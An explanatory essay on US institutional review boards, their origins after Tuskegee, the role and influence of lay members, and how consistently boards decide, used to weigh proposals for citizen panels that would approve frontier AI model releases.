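# Institutional review boards as a precedent for citizen approval of frontier AI releases

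## What is an institutional review board, and why compare it with citizen approval of AI releases?

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee in the United States that must approve a study on human subjects before it begins. Most other countries call such a body a research ethics committee. The board's members read the protocol (the study's written plan) and decide whether the investigator (the researcher who submitted it) may go ahead. Federal rules require every board to include at least one person who is not a scientist and at least one from outside the institution. People without scientific training have therefore helped decide for decades whether individual studies on human subjects may proceed.

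That half-century of board review bears on what to expect if a panel of ordinary citizens had to approve each frontier model, meaning an AI model among the most capable at the time of its release, before its developer could release it. Juries are a much older example of lay judgement, but they decide about past events, whereas a review board gives or withholds permission in advance, as the citizen panel would.

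### Where the boards came from

*Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), traces the legal requirement to one scandal. In 1932 the US Public Health Service began a study with the Tuskegee Institute to record the natural course of syphilis. It enrolled hundreds of African American men with and without the disease. By 1943 penicillin was the standard treatment. The researchers did not offer it to the infected men until 1972, when an Associated Press article exposed the study.

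The government appointed a panel to investigate Tuskegee, and the panel did not regard it as an isolated case. In *Report on Charge III*, the part of the panel's findings on general research policy, Katz, Brown and colleagues cited other cases in which doctors had injected cancer cells into elderly patients at a Brooklyn hospital and deliberately given hepatitis to intellectually disabled children at Willowbrook. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, had already required a committee's prior approval for human research at its own clinical centre since 1953, and in 1966 the Surgeon General extended prior review to institutions that received federal research grants. The panel wanted to keep that review, but it objected that the biomedical professions were largely regulating themselves, although experiments on people raised questions of social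 policy in which other professions and the general public ought to have a say.

Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974. Any institution that applied to the federal health department for money to do biomedical or behavioural research on people now had to have a board. The act also created an advisory commission, which studied how the boards were doing and gave its reasons for keeping them in the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects' *Institutional Review Boards* (1978). Investigators should not be the sole judges of their own studies, the commissioners argued, because they care about the knowledge they are after as well as about their subjects, and so always stand in a potential conflict. The commissioners also preferred local boards to regional or national ones. A committee inside the institution knows the conditions under which the research takes place and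 can work closely with the investigator. (A panel that ruled on AI models for a whole country would give up that advantage, and would also escape some of the awkwardness of judging colleagues.)

In 1991 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and other agencies adopted a shared regulation, the Common Rule, which sets the boards' membership, powers and approval criteria. At the time of GAO's report, nineteen departments and agencies besides HHS followed the rule in its original or revised form. It covers research that these agencies conduct or support. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate, similar rules for trials of drugs, devices and other products it regulates, whoever pays for them. Some research falls outside both sets of rules. GAO gives the example of privately funded research on a new surgical technique.

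In 1978 the commission wrote that some 500 institutions had boards. GAO later put the number of boards at about 2,300, run by about 1,800 organisations. Most are at universities, but independent boards, which have no tie to any organisation that conducts or sponsors research, reviewed 48 percent of research on certain investigational drugs in 2021, up from 25 percent in 2012.

### Who sits on a board

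HHS's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) requires a board to have at least five members of varying backgrounds, including at least one whose primary concerns are in scientific areas and at least one whose primary concerns are in nonscientific areas. At least one member must have no other affiliation with the institution and no immediate family member who has one. A member with a conflicting interest in a study may answer questions about it but may not take part in the review. The board may invite outside experts, who do not vote.

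"Lay member" can thus mean a non-scientist or someone from outside the institution. A hospital's own lawyer may count as a non-scientist, and a retired biologist from another town is an outsider. HHS guidance distinguishes scientists from non-scientists by how their training, background and occupation would incline them to view scientific activity. One person may also fill both places. *Institutional Review Board Community Members*, a 2012 interview study by the psychiatrist Robert Klitzman, notes that an NIH office ruled that this is allowed, and adds that the ruling arguably goes against the intent of the regulations. A board of the minimum size can therefore have one lay member and four scientists employed by the institution.

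Klitzman gives two reasons for having seats for nonscientists and outsiders. Their concerns are presumably closer to those of the subjects and the surrounding community, and they have less money or standing to gain or lose from the institution's research. The first reason is about point of view and the second is about independence, and a given member may satisfy only one of them. The regulation also links respect for the board's advice to the diversity of its members and their sensitivity to community attitudes. By that reasoning, a lay member is useful partly because other people will trust a decision that an outsider helped to make.

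Klitzman points out that the regulations do not settle who the lay members should be, how boards should choose them or what they should do once they join. Even so, every major US commission on the boards has recommended more lay members, according to Solomon's *Too Many Rationales, Not Enough Reason* (2016), whose title suggests that she finds the case for them weak.

### One trial, from submission to decision

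In a hypothetical trial, an investigator at a university hospital wants to test a new migraine tablet that the FDA has not approved. She plans to recruit 120 adults, give half of them the drug and half a placebo for six months, and take blood every month to check for liver damage. The Common Rule applies because NIH is funding the trial, and the FDA's rules also apply because the tablet is an experimental drug. The FDA's rules, published in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR, *Institutional Review Boards*, 1981), require a board to approve the trial before she starts.

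She sends the board her protocol and the consent form she plans to give patients. The first step is to decide which route the study will take.

| Route | What qualifies under the Common Rule | Who decides | Power to refuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exempt | Categories written into the rule, such as anonymous surveys and research on normal classroom practice | Usually no board review; federal guidance is that someone other than the investigator should confirm that the study fits | None, if the study fits |
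| Expedited | Listed kinds of research with no more than minimal risk, and minor changes to approved studies | The chair, or one or more experienced members | None; only the full board can refuse |
| Full-board | Other non-exempt research, including trials of experimental drugs | A majority of the members present at a meeting | Yes |

A study poses "minimal risk" if the harm or discomfort the investigator expects is no more likely or severe than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in a routine medical or psychological examination. Six months on an unproven drug exceeds that level, and her trial doesn't qualify for an exemption, so it goes to the full board. The FDA allows few exemptions, mainly for certain taste tests of food and for emergency use of a product on a patient whose life is in danger, which the doctor must report to the board within five working days. The FDA can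 also waive the requirement for board review on request.

At the meeting the members work through the criteria in the Common Rule, and they must find that the study meets every one that applies:

- The design is sound and exposes nobody to unnecessary risk. Where possible, the investigator should use procedures that the patients are undergoing anyway, so a member might ask whether some of the monthly blood samples could come from their ordinary care.
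- The remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the benefits that patients can expect, if any, and to the importance of the knowledge.
- The selection of subjects is fair. If she had planned to recruit only the hospital's junior staff because they were close at hand, the board should object.
- Each patient gives informed consent, and the investigator documents it. The form must open with the key reasons for and against joining, in language that patients can understand. It must cover foreseeable risks, alternative treatments, what happens if the drug injures someone, and the freedom to leave at any time without penalty.
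- Where appropriate, the plan provides for monitoring the data for signs of harm and for keeping records confidential.

Suppose the board has nine members and six attend the meeting, including its only non-scientist, a retired schoolteacher. The board can vote on the trial only if a majority of its members are present, including at least one non-scientist, so it couldn't vote without her. But approval takes only a majority of those present, which is four, so the five scientists can approve the trial over her objection. The rule doesn't require the unaffiliated member to attend, if that is someone else.

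The board can approve the study, require changes before approving it, or disapprove it. In this case the members ask for a plainer consent form and a rule on when to stop treating a patient whose liver tests worsen. The investigator makes the changes and may then begin. If the board had rejected the study, it would have had to give her written reasons and a chance to reply. An institution's officials may block a study that the board has approved, but they cannot let one go ahead without the board's approval.

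After approving a trial, the board must review it again at least once a year while patients are taking the drug. The investigator must report unexpected problems promptly and may not change the protocol without the board's agreement, except to remove an immediate hazard. If the trial leads to unexpected serious harm, the board can suspend or end its approval. In *Human Subjects Research*, testimony to Congress on behalf of GAO, Kutz (2009) called the boards the primary oversight mechanism for testing on humans, and on paper their powers match that description.

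### How citizen sign-off would differ

Citizen sign-off would require a panel of ordinary citizens, usually drawn by lot, to approve each frontier model before release. A refusal by the panel would stop the release, much as a review board's refusal stops a study. There is at least one similar proposal in research ethics. An article on Social Science Space suggests replacing the standing boards with a system modelled on jury service, in which people called at random would serve briefly, so that no permanent bureaucracy would have a reason to expand its own work.

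The comparison has one large weakness, which is that lay members are usually a small minority on a review board but would make up the whole of a citizen panel. In their 1995 article *The Institutional Review Board and Beyond*, Harold Edgar and David Rothman describe outsiders as "everywhere a distinct minority" and report that insiders dominate the discussion. Lay members have therefore been observed only where specialists outnumber them and they can rely on those specialists to explain the science. This is weak evidence about what a dozen or a hundred citizens would do on their own. The boards' record should be a better guide to problems that come from having to ask permission each time, whoever grants it, and delay is probably one of them.

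Some of the boards' habits may also come from pressures that a citizen panel wouldn't face. Edgar and Rothman observe that board members are colleagues of the applicants and must keep working with those they disappoint, and that most are researchers who will one day submit protocols of their own. Citizens who serve only once would have none of these ties to an AI developer.

The two bodies would also face different questions. Under the Common Rule, boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces, such as effects on public policy. The board for the migraine trial considers what the tablet may do to 120 patients, not what cheap migraine drugs would do to the health system. Much of the public's worry about frontier models concerns long-range effects on people who never agreed to anything, so a citizen panel under a similar restriction would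 have to leave out much of what it was set up to judge. Without the restriction, the panel would be judging long-range effects, which review boards have never had to do.

Both arrangements approve applications case by case. The alternative is to fix rules in advance and let anything that satisfies them proceed. The Common Rule uses both methods. Its exempt categories are fixed in advance, so an investigator planning an anonymous survey can read the category and know, before contacting anyone, that no board will vote on her study. But nobody can say whether the migraine trial's risks are "reasonable" until a group of people has examined the drug and the patients and decided. The group can consider things that no rule-writer foresaw. However, the applicant has to wait for a decision and can't be sure what it will be, since another group might have decided differently.

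Case-by-case review of research arose partly because general rules had proved unsatisfactory. After the trials of Nazi doctors at Nuremberg, professional bodies issued a series of research ethics codes. Katz and colleagues recount that the codes were brief, open to several readings, and sometimes in conflict with each other. Committees emerged to apply the principles to actual projects. The panel was also dissatisfied with committees that had only vague standards to apply and published none of their decisions, so nobody could learn from them. It hoped that published rulings would gradually form workable standards, as judges' decisions form the common law.

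The panel that investigated Tuskegee also proposed a permanent national board, with members from the public at large, whose main job would be to write detailed rules for research. A local group made up mainly of biomedical professionals would review each protocol, and a separate group of laymen and professionals would advise subjects about consent. Congress never created the national board, and the regulations put lay members on the committees that decide on individual studies. The same choice exists for AI. Citizens could help write the conditions that every frontier model must meet and leave specialists to check each model, or they could vote on the models one by one. Citizen approval is the second option, but the panel recommended something closer to the first, even though it insisted on a public voice.

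## What do lay members do on these boards, and do more lay seats change decisions?

In the hypothetical migraine trial, five scientists could outvote the schoolteacher, so most of her influence depends on what she says before the vote and whether anyone acts on it. Few researchers have observed board meetings directly. Most of the evidence comes from interviews and surveys in which people describe their own boards, and these accounts may be inaccurate if, for example, a chair overestimates how much he listens to lay members.

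### What lay members do at meetings

The best observational evidence comes from *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards* (2012). Lidz, Simon and colleagues taped 17 meetings that community members attended at large American medical research centres and coded the transcripts. They also interviewed 15 community members and 152 other members and staff. They defined a community member as someone with no affiliation to the institution.

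Their results depend on how boards divide the work. A board usually assigns each protocol to a primary reviewer, who presents it at the meeting, and often to a second or third reviewer, who adds comments. The other members may speak but have no assigned task.

Community members were seldom primary reviewers, and they were hesitant about the role. As second or third reviewers, they participated less than other members in the same position. They played a markedly greater role when they had no assignment, and they then concentrated more than other reviewers on what the consent form disclosed. When they reviewed a protocol, they were more likely than other reviewers to raise confidentiality. This is a little surprising, because in an earlier survey that Klitzman cites, unaffiliated members were less likely than doctors and nurses to name privacy as very important to them. Either the samples differed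 or members' survey answers are a poor guide to what they do at meetings.

*The Silent Majority* (Candilis, Lidz and colleagues, 2012), by the same team, puts "markedly greater" in context. It analysed meetings at eight of the 25 American medical centres with the most NIH funding, and found that chairs and primary reviewers contributed a lot to the discussion of each protocol, while other members contributed little. The team concluded that smaller boards might do the same work equally well. Lay members are thus most active when they are not primary reviewers, a position in which hardly anyone says much. A silent layperson isn't unusual, since a cardiologist with no assignment may say nothing either, but lay members are assigned as primary reviewers less often than other members.

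*An Observational Descriptive Study of IRB Decision Making* (Lidz, Candilis and colleagues, 2009) reports early findings from the project. Committees appeared to focus mostly on reducing risks to subjects and on the quality of the research, and to spend less time revising consent forms than the team had expected. One lay member told the researchers that the general idea was to assign people as secondary reviewers if they really shouldn't be primary ones. A lawyer on one committee couldn't understand the medical side, and so saw the main job as checking whether the consent form fairly described what would happen and what the risks were.

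Boards elsewhere divide the work similarly. *Nonscientist IRB Members at the NIH* (Allison, Abbott and Wichman, 2008) surveyed the 28 non-scientists on the boards that review NIH's own research. Of the 89 percent who replied, nearly three quarters thought reviewing the consent document was their primary duty. Colombia requires a community member on every committee. In *A blank check or a global public good*, an interview study of these committees, community members said they read only the consent form and stayed out of the discussion of the protocol.

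Boards have a good reason to give the consent form to a layperson. One chair told Klitzman that doctors find the form straightforward because they know all the words, and have great trouble reading it as someone with a sixth-grade education would. But scientists read consent forms too. In the University of Utah's *The IRB and me*, a psychologist on one of the university's boards says he reads the form first, to find out what he would think he was agreeing to. A board that leaves the form to its lay member is probably getting less than it could from both the lay member and the scientists.

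### Cases where a lay member changed a study

The other member in the Utah article is Sarah George, who worked as a nanny for 20 years and has two children with complicated medical needs. While reviewing a study, she recognised the researchers' emergency contact number as the appointments line of the local children's hospital, where she knew callers could get lost for hours. She told the board that the number had to reach someone who would pick up. Her colleagues said they would never have known. She also regularly asks researchers to state the hours when someone will answer.

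The correction was small, but a patient with a bad reaction at night might have needed that number. George noticed the problem because she had spent years on the phone with that hospital, not because she lacked scientific training. Most people without that training would have missed it, as the scientists did.

Some boards give lay opinions extra weight. One chair in Klitzman's study said that when his board was choosing between asking for minor revisions and postponing a decision on the protocol, it postponed if the community members found the consent form unclear. Lay members on that board can therefore delay a study, which is much more power than the regulation gives them.

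Laypeople may also judge risk itself differently. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which healthy volunteers rated the risks of typical research procedures higher than the federal categories would put them. If lay members brought that view to meetings, they might ask for more safeguards or vote against more studies. However, the volunteers gave individual ratings and hadn't discussed the procedures with specialists who thought the risk was low.

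The accounts of lay members changing a study come from universities and people who run boards, so they are more likely to include successes than failures. They show that a layperson can catch something specialists miss, but no lay member stopped a study in any of them.

### Whom do lay members represent?

Klitzman interviewed 46 people at 34 institutions between 2007 and 2009. Most were chairs or administrators, so his study mainly shows how the people in charge see lay members. These people were often unsure who the lay members were supposed to be and whether they represented anyone. Lay members seem no surer, since Anderson found in an earlier study, which Klitzman cites, that 16 of them from 11 institutions were unclear about whom they represented.

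Part of the trouble is that "represent" can mean at least three things. A lay member might resemble the local population, speak up for future study participants, or see things as a non-scientist would.

The boards do badly at finding community members who resemble the public. One chair described a medical malpractice lawyer and a retired director of research as excellent members, but said neither was what people mean by a community member. *Community Member's Perspective* (Butcher, 2020) gives a first-person example. Butcher is a retired professor of medicine who did research for more than 50 years, and for 25 of those years he also served on review boards as a representative of the institution's scientists. He joined another board as a community member representing the public after talking with his own doctor, who ran it. He is surely a useful member, and the US rule allows him to hold the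 unaffiliated seat, but the public gets very little from having him in it.

Sohini Sengupta and Bernard Lo found the same pattern on a larger scale in the most widely cited survey of lay members. They questioned 32 lay members from 11 medical boards in 2000. According to Relias Media's *IRBs' lay members want more education, respect*, a trade-press report that includes an interview with Sengupta, 23 of the 32 (72 percent) had graduate or professional degrees. Three were lawyers, six had PhDs and one was a dentist.

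Choosing someone from the right group doesn't guarantee that they will represent it well, either. One board in Klitzman's study relied on an American Indian adviser who turned out to know little about doing research in Indian communities. The chair of another board was pleased that its clergymen promoted its studies in church, which helped recruit subjects. Klitzman objects that recruitment was never the purpose of the seat and could give the member a conflict of interest. A minister who recruits for a study is acting for the hospital, although the board needed him to represent his congregation.

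The evidence on whether lay members speak for research subjects is mixed. Sengupta told Relias Media that giving subjects a voice was one of the main reasons her interviewees had joined, and several had joined because of a relative's experience in a trial. But in a 1986 survey that Tumilty and colleagues describe, lay members ranked representing participants' perspectives fairly low among their responsibilities. In the NIH survey by Allison and colleagues, two thirds of the non-scientists and more than three quarters of the scientists agreed that non-scientists represent community views.

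The third meaning fits the recordings best. Lidz and colleagues concluded that the community members they observed gave a non-scientific view of the protocol and the consent form more than they represented the community. A board can fill this modest role without asking how typical of the population the member is.

How boards recruit helps explain why so few lay members resemble the public. Klitzman found that boards often recruited lay members by word of mouth. In a 2023 survey with 76 respondents from an accrediting association's membership, the most common method was referral by someone already on the board, and almost half of respondents had trouble recruiting unaffiliated members. George joined because her sister worked for the board. People who join this way tend to be educated, have time, and think well of research.

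Drawing citizens by lot, the usual method in proposals for citizen sign-off, would end recruitment through friends and colleagues. But a citizen drawn by lot would still have to decide whether to vote according to her own view or to speak for the people with the most to lose.

### Three explanations for their limited influence

Lay members may have little influence because there are too few of them, because they don't understand the science, or because boards give them little to review besides the consent form. People who write about the boards often don't distinguish between these explanations, although each calls for a different remedy.

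When the lawyer Nancy Dubler set up a course for lay members in New York, she found that many chairs had only one lay member on a board of 20 to 25. The National Academies' workshop report *Increasing the Role of the Public in Research Oversight* also gives her impression of seven major boards in the city, where lay members were few and mostly silent. Being the only person on a board of 25 to object to a study would take courage. But Candilis and colleagues found that most members say little, whatever their training, which is evidence against the idea that adding lay members would by itself change the discussion. A second or third lay member with no assignment might also stay quiet. Additional lay members should have more effect on the vote than on the discussion.

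Lack of knowledge has the most testimony to support it. Klitzman reports that non-scientists had difficulty with key parts of protocols and felt unable to contribute much, and that 78 percent of Sengupta and Lo's interviewees wanted more education. Only seven of the 32 had received a formal orientation, which in some cases was an hour's conversation. Training hadn't improved much two decades later, when more than three quarters of respondents to the 2023 survey said their institutions gave lay members no training beyond what other members got. At Duke University, members who joined without an orientation reported needing about a year to feel comfortable, according to the trade article *Expert tips for retaining community members*.

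However, one of Sengupta and Lo's interviewees, who counted as a non-scientist but had a background in research, did know something about a drug the board was discussing. Two patients had suffered adverse events, and he asked whether anyone had checked if these were related to patients not following the treatment as directed. He said the others looked at him as if he had just landed from Krypton and continued the conversation without answering. He had the knowledge but lacked standing on the board. If that is common, training will help less than its advocates expect, because boards will still ignore well-informed questions from members who lack standing.

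Intimidation of lay members may be fairly common. In the same survey, 88 percent of lay members said they had occasionally felt intimidated or disrespected, although 94 percent described their experience of working with the scientists as positive. The sample probably understates the problem. Sengupta and Lo approached more than 20 boards and got access to members of 11. Those members had served for an average of 8.4 years, so the survey would have missed anyone whom the scientists had intimidated into leaving early.

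NIH's boards are an exception. *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research*, a later literature review, contrasts them with boards at academic health centres. Non-scientists at NIH reported that they contributed actively to decisions and that the other members listened, whereas lay members at academic centres reported feeling ill prepared and not respected. The same federal minimum applies to both, and there's no obvious reason why NIH's non-scientists should know more pharmacology, so how the chair and scientists behave may explain much of the difference. However, this rests on about 25 people's opinions of their own influence, and nobody recorded the meetings to check them.

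How a board describes the lay role may matter too. Tumilty and colleagues discuss a comparison between non-scientists on review boards and members of community advisory boards, which advise researchers but don't approve studies. The non-scientists saw themselves as lacking expertise, while the advisory members, who had about as little scientific training, saw themselves as experts on their own communities.

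The third explanation is how boards assign work. Bruce Gordon, who chairs a board at the University of Nebraska, is quoted in *Nurture input from community members* as saying that lay members "tend to get shunted" into tasks that others expect them to be good at, such as reviewing the consent form. According to another trade article, *Best practices to engender a more balanced IRB input*, reporting on the form gives a newcomer an important job and a guaranteed turn to speak, but may also pigeonhole someone whose duty, like every other member's, is to consider the whole study.

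The recordings by Lidz and colleagues only partly fit this explanation. Community members became more active when they had no assigned review, which suggests that an assignment can hold them back. But even then, they gave more of their attention to consent than other reviewers did. Perhaps they had learned to see consent as their subject, or it was the part they could follow. Some may also have been glad of the smaller job, since they were hesitant about being primary reviewers.

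The causes probably reinforce each other. A new member who can't follow a drug trial's pharmacology gets the consent form to review, so she never has to learn the pharmacology. After a few years, the chair can correctly say that she isn't ready to present a drug trial.

### Boards with more lay seats

In 2001 the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, a federal body, proposed raising the share of lay members to at least a quarter. The Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, proposed the same minimum in a report released in 2002, but reserved those seats for unaffiliated members. It also asked boards to aim for consensus and, if they couldn't reach it, to approve a study only if three quarters of the voting members voted for it.

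The proposed voting rule would have mattered at least as much as the extra seats. On a board of nine with everyone present, five votes approve a study under the Common Rule. The Institute's proposal would require seven votes and at least three unaffiliated members, so those three could block a study if they voted together. On a board of twelve, three unaffiliated members would need one ally to block a study. Without the change in voting, unaffiliated members with a quarter of the seats would have been easy to outvote.

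The Institute also proposed a way around the knowledge problem, in which separate groups would first review the science and the investigators' financial conflicts, then pass their findings to the ethics board so it could concentrate on whether the study was acceptable. This was the most controversial part of the report. Some people at the workshop that the National Academies described feared that it would slow review down, and a dean at Yale was uneasy about separating science from ethics. His worry has some force, because whether a risk is worth taking depends on how much the study is likely to find out, and a board that relies on another group to assess this no longer makes the whole judgement itself.

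Dubler found that some chairs welcomed the prospect of more lay members, while others worried that the newcomers would miss meetings and leave the board without a quorum, leak scientific secrets, lower the quality of discussion because they were uninformed, and slow everything down. Some chairs thought non-scientists had nothing to contribute. Lay members complained chiefly that other members didn't listen. They also disagreed about training. Some wanted more information, while others thought they should have no special education because their role was to bring the "wisdom of everyman". That disagreement is hard to resolve, since a layperson who learns enough to question a trial's design may come to think about it much as the scientists do.

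Western IRB, an independent company that reviewed studies for more than 60 institutions, already exceeded the proposed quarter. It generally put three physicians, three other scientists and three non-scientists on each panel. It paid them, gave new members about three days of training and assigned each a mentor for the first weeks. It also screened applicants for the ability to disagree with a physician without feeling sidelined, and in 2002 it turned down 19 of 33. Its president, Angela Bowen, said that these measures worked well and that the board had little trouble finding or keeping members.

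Western IRB also shows how much the definition of a lay member matters. Bowen described 80 of its 93 members (86 percent) as community members because they had no affiliation with the company. But 47 of the 80 were physicians or other scientists, and the 33 non-scientists made up 35 percent of all members. Under a rule that reserves seats for unaffiliated members, as the Institute of Medicine proposed, scientists from elsewhere could fill every reserved seat.

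Other countries set different minimums. Around 2010, according to *Research ethics committees in the regulation of clinical research*, England required a third of each committee to be lay members. Finland required at least two lay members, and Canada required one community representative. *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)*, a study of a committee that had left laypeople off its panels, cites World Health Organization advice that committees should have enough lay members to influence discussions and decisions.

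England's one-third rule doesn't seem to have removed the problems that American boards have. In *Evidence from UK Research Ethics Committee members*, some members said the lead reviewers and the chair do much to shape the discussion, and the American recordings showed something similar. Tumilty and colleagues mention another British study in which some committee members couldn't say whether they were there as experts or as laypeople, so a committee can meet a one-third requirement even when its members are unsure who counts as lay.

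The University of Utah has gone furthest in giving seats to lay members. Only two of the ten members of its Panel C are scientists. The others have ties to groups often overlooked in research, including refugees, prisoners, Pacific Islanders and people with cognitive impairments. One teaches third-grade pupils with autism. The university set up the panel with pilot funding after discussions during the pandemic and after the murder of George Floyd. The board's staff had begun to wonder what a panel made up mostly of community members would do differently.

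Scientists are a minority on Panel C and can be outvoted on every decision, which makes it the closest thing to a citizen panel among American review boards. The public account of it, AAHRPP's *University of Utah IRB*, is encouraging but thin. AAHRPP is an association that accredits research protection programmes, and its profile relies on the panel's creators and one of its members. Ann Johnson, who directed the university's boards at the time, also co-wrote the scoping review. Heather Brown, who holds one of the panel's ten votes, worked for the board's office and recruited many of the other members.

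More important, scientists and the board's staff choose which studies go to Panel C, picking those they think suit community review. In the one case that AAHRPP describes in any detail, researchers wanted to perform a potentially risky surgical procedure on healthy people for a study and were unsure how to explain it. They asked to bring the study to Panel C, and the reported result was better wording in the consent form. That may have been the right outcome, but the panel's lay majority made the same kind of contribution that a single lay member makes on a conventional board. Because the researchers came voluntarily for help with the wording, the case can't show whether the panel would have refused the study.

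The profile also credits the panel with helping to get more consent forms translated into Spanish and with advising researchers before they submit a proposal. Advice at that stage might well change more than a vote does, because the design is still open. Members can give this advice without having the power to approve or refuse proposals.

### What would show whether lay seats change decisions

No published study seems to compare the decisions of boards with different shares of lay members. Tumilty and colleagues searched the literature up to February 2022 and included 38 studies of members' expertise and training. One of their main findings was that there is little research on how membership affects decisions. Comparing England with the United States wouldn't show whether lay members change decisions, because the countries differ in too many other ways.

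Each of the three explanations predicts something that a board could test:

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | How to test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too few seats | Boards with more lay members reach different decisions, even with the same training and division of work | Send the same protocols to boards that differ only in their lay share |
| Too little knowledge | Lay members who understand the science raise more than consent wording | Train a random half of lay members, then compare what they raise |
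| Assignment to consent forms | The same people raise other matters once they have to present a whole protocol | Choose primary reviewers by lot |

Researchers would need a separate test of whether boards take lay members less seriously because of their low standing. They could put the same written question to different boards, from a lay member in some and a scientist in others, and compare how often the boards followed it up.

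Something close to the first test has been tried in grant review. *Exploring the potential role of community engagement* describes how the University of California, Irvine recruited 21 community reviewers to assess research proposals alongside scientists. The university then convened one mixed panel and one panel of scientists only, and both discussed the same four proposals. The design is right, but four proposals are very few, and with only one panel of each kind, a single forceful chair might explain any difference between them. Grant panels also judge which proposals deserve money, not whether a study may go ahead.

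Utah has ten panels, so it could easily run a better version. It could pick protocols at random, send each to both Panel C and an ordinary panel, and record the final votes and every change either panel required. With random selection, staff would no longer choose the studies, and Panel C would sometimes review one whose investigators had not asked for its help.

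## Do different boards reach the same decision on the same study?

Studies at several sites have already provided a rough version of that comparison many times, though without varying the share of lay members. Until recently, a trial at twenty American hospitals usually went to twenty boards, which reviewed much the same protocol under the same federal rules. An investigator could compare the boards' letters to see how much they agreed.

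Lura Abbott and Christine Grady reviewed 43 studies of American boards in *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (2011). Some described how boards were organised, and others examined how multiple boards handled the same protocol. Abbott and Grady concluded that boards differed in their decisions, in how they read the federal regulations and in how long they took.

This literature probably makes boards look somewhat worse than they are. Many of the comparisons come from investigators writing about reviews of their own studies, and an investigator whose study was easily approved by twenty boards has little reason to publish a paper about it. A comparison based on a single protocol also shows how widely boards can disagree, but not how often they do.

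### One protocol, many boards

In *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research*, Green, Lowery and colleagues (2006) described seeking approval for one study at 43 sites in the Department of Veterans Affairs' national system of hospitals and clinics. The study would observe care without changing it. One board ruled it exempt, ten gave it expedited review, 31 required full board review, and one refused it as too risky. The boards at two randomly chosen sites would have treated the study differently about 44 percent of the time.

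Silverman and colleagues' *Variability among institutional review boards' decisions* (2001) examined a trial in which patients had more at stake. The trial compared the traditional volume of air per breath with a smaller one in ventilated patients with acute lung injury. Sixteen hospitals used the same protocol, and all sixteen boards answered a survey and supplied the consent forms they had approved. Patients on a ventilator often can't make decisions, so the rules on consent largely determine who gets into such a trial. Five boards let investigators obtain consent by telephone, which matters if a patient's only relative lives in another state. Three allowed prisoners to take part, and one waived the consent requirement.

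The consent forms varied too. Federal regulations specify the basic elements of informed consent, and only three of the sixteen forms contained them all. Six lacked one element, four lacked two, one lacked three and two lacked four. The reading level ran from about eighth grade to beyond the end of high school, averaging near the end of eleventh grade. Even the easiest form to read was too hard for the sixth-grade reader one of Klitzman's chairs had in mind.

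Real trials are imperfect tests of review boards because there is no agreed correct decision to compare the boards' decisions with. For *Inconsistency and Institutional Review Boards* (1982), Goldman and Katz therefore wrote three medical protocols with serious flaws in their ethics, scientific design and consent forms. Twenty-two boards at major universities reviewed the same three protocols and applied ethical, scientific and consent standards inconsistently. GAO's later test, in which one of three boards approved a fake medical device, also had a known right answer.

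The Health Research Authority, which coordinates 67 committees in England, regularly has several of them review the same project in an exercise called Shared Ethical Debate. Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, analysed the minutes from two of these exercises and from a separate "mystery shopper" exercise. They sorted each committee's points into themes and defined the top themes for each exercise. A committee's consistency score was the share of the themes it raised that were top themes. Only one committee in the three exercises scored above one half.

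A low score isn't always a bad sign. If a committee catches every common problem and also notices four things that all the others missed, the extra four lower its score. The score also measures what committees discuss, and two committees can raise different concerns and still both approve the project. But a low score does suggest that the changes an applicant has to make depend a good deal on which committee she gets.

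### Which differences matter

Some of this variation harms nobody. Hospitals have different contact numbers and different policies on who pays if a study injures someone, so their consent forms should differ. If one board wants the form to say "study doctor" and another prefers "investigator", the research team loses an afternoon making the change, but patients aren't affected.

Differences in wording matter when they change what a patient learns. Someone who reads at an eighth-grade level could probably understand the plainest form in the ventilator trial but not the hardest. A form that leaves out a required element, such as the other treatments available, may leave out what a particular patient most needed to know.

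Disagreement about the level of risk has larger effects, because the assessed risk determines how much scrutiny a study gets. One board exempted the Veterans Affairs study, giving up the power to stop it, while another rejected it. Either the first board left people at its site unprotected from a dangerous study, or the second kept out useful research that was harmless.

Even so, one refusal among 43 sites does limited damage. The investigators lose a site and perhaps a little of the sample's variety, but the study goes ahead elsewhere. A local board's veto is therefore fairly weak, and a study can usually survive a mistaken refusal. A citizen panel that decided on an AI model for a whole country would have a much stronger veto, because no other panel could decide differently.

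### Why boards disagree

Boards reach different decisions partly because the standards are vague. The Common Rule requires boards to check that risks are "reasonable" in relation to benefits, but it gives no scale for weighing them. It does define "minimal risk", but the definition leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Shah, Whittle and colleagues asked 188 board chairs to classify the risk of common procedures in research on children (*How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards for Pediatric Research?*, 2004). For an allergy skin test, 23 percent chose minimal risk, 43 percent a minor increase over minimal risk, and 27 percent more than a minor increase.

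These labels have legal consequences because a board cannot by itself approve research that exposes children to more than a minor increase over minimal risk and offers them no direct benefit. About a quarter of the chairs put a common allergy test in a category that could keep their boards from approving a study, while nearly a quarter put it in the lowest risk category.

Boards also differ in their members and in how much time and help those members have. Researchers who survey boards tend to blame uneven resources, and expect larger staffs and better training to bring decisions closer together. But even within a single board, primary reviewers do so much of the talking that the choice of reviewer may matter nearly as much as the choice of board. A neurologist presenting the migraine trial might dwell on whether a placebo is fair to people in pain, while a liver specialist might spend the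 same ten minutes on the blood tests.

Some disagreement comes from real differences in state law and medical practice. Green, Goodman and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research*, point out that a treatment may be standard care at one site and not at another, which changes how much risk the research adds. If one hospital already tests its migraine patients' livers every month, the trial's blood samples add almost no risk there. The Veterans Affairs result is harder to explain this way, because those sites belonged to one national health system and the study did not alter anyone's treatment.

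Laura Stark, who studies how boards make decisions, identifies another cause of disagreement between boards, one that better funding wouldn't remove. According to the National Academies' workshop report *Multisite and Multidisciplinary Studies*, she found that members rarely judged a protocol by reasoning from broad rules such as the Common Rule. Instead, they compared it with cases they had already decided. Stark calls these cases local precedents, and each board has its own.

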